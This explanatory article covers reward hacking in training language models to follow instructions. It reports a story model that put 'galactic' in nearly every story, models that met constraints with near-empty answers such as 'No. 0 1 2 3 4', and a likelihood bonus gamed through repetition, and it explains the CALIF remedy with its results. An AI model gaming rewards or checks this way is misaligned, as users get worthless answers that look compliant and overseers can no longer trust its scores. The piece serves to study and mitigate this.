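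Preference models can also be gamed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a story-writing model trained only on a preference reward ended up using one theme for every prompt, and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic". The remedy was to look for such habits during training and penalize each one. This made them much rarer, although the most common ones never disappeared. In a keyword test, a simple warning sign would be a word that is on none of the lists but appears in most of the texts.

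### Full marks for almost empty answers

Yoon and colleagues studied the same problem in October 2026. They first tested frontier models already in use on the IFBench prompts, each of which combines an ordinary request with added constraints. Programs checked whether each answer met the constraints, and three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well it dealt with the request.

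Every model tested with and without the constraints did well on the requests alone. Adding the constraints lowered quality, most of all in the models that satisfied the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, answered one request with a full explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The verifier gave this full marks, and the judges gave it 2.00. The constraint did not force such a poor answer, because a proper explanation can easily contain five numbers.

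The researchers also compared three pairs of models from the open OLMo 3 family before and after training with verifier rewards. In every pair, the later version satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. The training also included other tasks, so this comparison alone can't show that the constraint reward caused these changes.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the answer. Then:

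> log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*)

The left side measures how likely *y* is as an answer to the whole prompt. The first term on the right is high when the answer meets the constraints, and a verifier can stand in for it. The second is high when *y* would be a likely answer to the request without the constraints. The third doesn't depend on the answer, so it can be ignored. Ordinary verifier-reward training includes only the first term. If the request is "write a short story", a bare list of 20 words can get a perfect score on that term even though it is a very unlikely answer under the second.

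### Two bounds and three regions

A developer can easily estimate the missing term by showing a language model the request without the constraints and averaging the log-probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. Yoon and colleagues call this average the log-likelihood. It is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so values closer to zero mean more predictable text.

Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards answers whose log-likelihood falls within a certain range. Before training, it sets the range for each prompt in three steps:

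1. The starting model answers the full prompt, with the constraints.
2. It also answers the request alone, without them.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model scores both answers as responses to the request alone. The first score is the lower bound and the second is the upper bound.

The lower bound reflects how natural the model's answers were when it first tried to meet the constraints, and training should not make them less natural. The upper bound reflects how predictable an ordinary answer is, and any answer more predictable than that is suspicious.

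During training, the reward for each answer depends on its region:

| Log-likelihood of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | Verifier reward |
| Between the bounds | Verifier reward + 0.1, if the verifier reward is above 0 |
| Above the upper bound | 0 |

The verifier reward is the share of constraints that the answer meets. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, no answer gets the bonus, and any answer above the upper bound still gets zero. The method doesn't require a judge model. Most training of this kind already keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, so the method adds at most one more pass through that copy per answer.

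Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. The 95,373 training prompts had one to five constraints each. These are the averages over the five settings on IFBench, with quality rated by GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | Before training | Verifier reward only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (0 to 100) | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
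| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |

Compared with training on the verifier reward alone, CALIF kept about 43 percent of the gain in constraint satisfaction and avoided the loss in quality. The difference in quality is clearest for prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards. The quality of those answers fell by 2.05 points with the verifier reward alone, compared with 0.28 with CALIF, so many of the new passes under the verifier reward came from worse answers.

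The verifier reward produced its largest gains in constraint satisfaction and its largest losses in quality on constraints about words, the type closest to keyword coverage. Answers to these prompts also became much shorter. One prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The model trained on the verifier reward listed the four words with the required marks but defined none of them. The model trained with CALIF used the marks and briefly defined each word.

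All the quality scores come from judge models. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, it rated CALIF's answer better in 1,065 of 1,500 cases and the other answer better in 222. This agrees with the ratings, but the same judge produced those too. Results on three other instruction-following benchmarks are more reassuring because those benchmarks use more detailed criteria. On them, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and the verifier reward did so in 14.

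### Why likelihood needs an upper limit

A simpler reward would add a bonus that grows with the likelihood of the answer. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, and also tested CALIF with each bound removed:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier reward only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
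| Bonus grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The growing bonus produced the worst quality because the model learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to another repetition, so each one improves the average. Training with this bonus reduced the share of unique two-token sequences in an answer from 71 percent to 18 percent.

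The verifier reward raised typical perplexity from about 4.5 to about 370, and the growing bonus lowered it to about 2. Quality was poor at both extremes, so a reward that includes perplexity should penalize both very high and very low values.

The exact position of the bounds matters less. When the researchers recalculated them from eight answers of each kind and made the range slightly narrower or wider, quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04.

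### Judge rewards and stronger regularization

Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the same 0.1 bonus to answers that a judge model rated above its own average. The judge was either the starting model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Bonus from | Tülu 3 8B: constraints | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
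| Starting model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

The larger judge produced the highest quality scores for both models, and CALIF satisfied the most constraints. The quality scores probably overstate the benefit of the judge rewards, because training and evaluation used the same rating instructions. On this evidence, a developer who can afford a good judge has no strong reason to avoid one. CALIF is cheaper and does not require a written description of a good answer.

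An even easier option is to strengthen the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, known as KL regularization. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Ramamurthy and colleagues showed that the penalty helps in a task where GPT-2 had to continue film reviews positively. Removing the penalty raised the score for positive sentiment from 0.60 to 0.84 but lowered human ratings of coherence from 3.46 to 3.16 out of 5.

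Yoon and colleagues found that a stronger penalty restored quality but left little improvement in constraint satisfaction. They raised the penalty's strength, *β*, in steps from 0 to 0.05 on Qwen3-1.7B with the ordinary verifier reward. At 0.05, quality was back at its starting value of 3.98, and constraint satisfaction had risen only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF reached 28.78 at about the same quality. This is probably because the penalty discourages every change in the model's behavior, including those needed to follow the constraints.

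### Applying CALIF to a long keyword list

None of these experiments trained a model on lists of dozens or hundreds of keywords. One model had 32 billion parameters, and the rest had at most 8 billion. CALIF's standard settings would probably need to change for long lists.

The bonus is too small to lift the baker story above a bare list. The list is a very unlikely answer to "write a short story", so it falls below the lower bound, but it keeps its verifier reward of 1.00. If the baker story falls between the bounds, it earns 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.90. With the two weaker stories at 0.85 and 0.75, the advantages are +1.39 for the list and +0.28 for the baker story. The baker story's advantage is zero under coverage alone, so the bonus helps, but training would still favor the list.

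The small bonus works in the published experiments, probably because it breaks ties. With one to five constraints, many attempts at a prompt earn the same verifier reward. If all four attempts meet every constraint and two of them also get the bonus, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages are the same for a bonus of any size. Yoon and colleagues found that quality held up even with a bonus of 0.001. Ties are less common with 20 keywords, because attempts can differ by a single keyword.

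Raising the bonus above 0.20 would put the story ahead in this example, and at 0.5 the story earns 1.30. The researchers tested bonuses up to 1.0 without losing quality, though larger ones lowered constraint satisfaction more. Another option is to give no reward below the lower bound. This would work like the coherence verdict, but it could also penalize good texts, since a story that includes 20 unrelated words may be less predictable than the starting model's attempt with 13.

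Average log-likelihood can also hide a small amount of keyword stuffing in a long text. Suppose an 80-token story averages −1.20 per token, and the model adds four stray keywords to the end, each a single token with a log-probability of −10. The average drops to −1.62, which may be enough to lose the bonus. In a 1,000-token report with the same starting average, the same four words lower it only to −1.24. For long texts, scoring each paragraph separately and using the lowest result would be safer.
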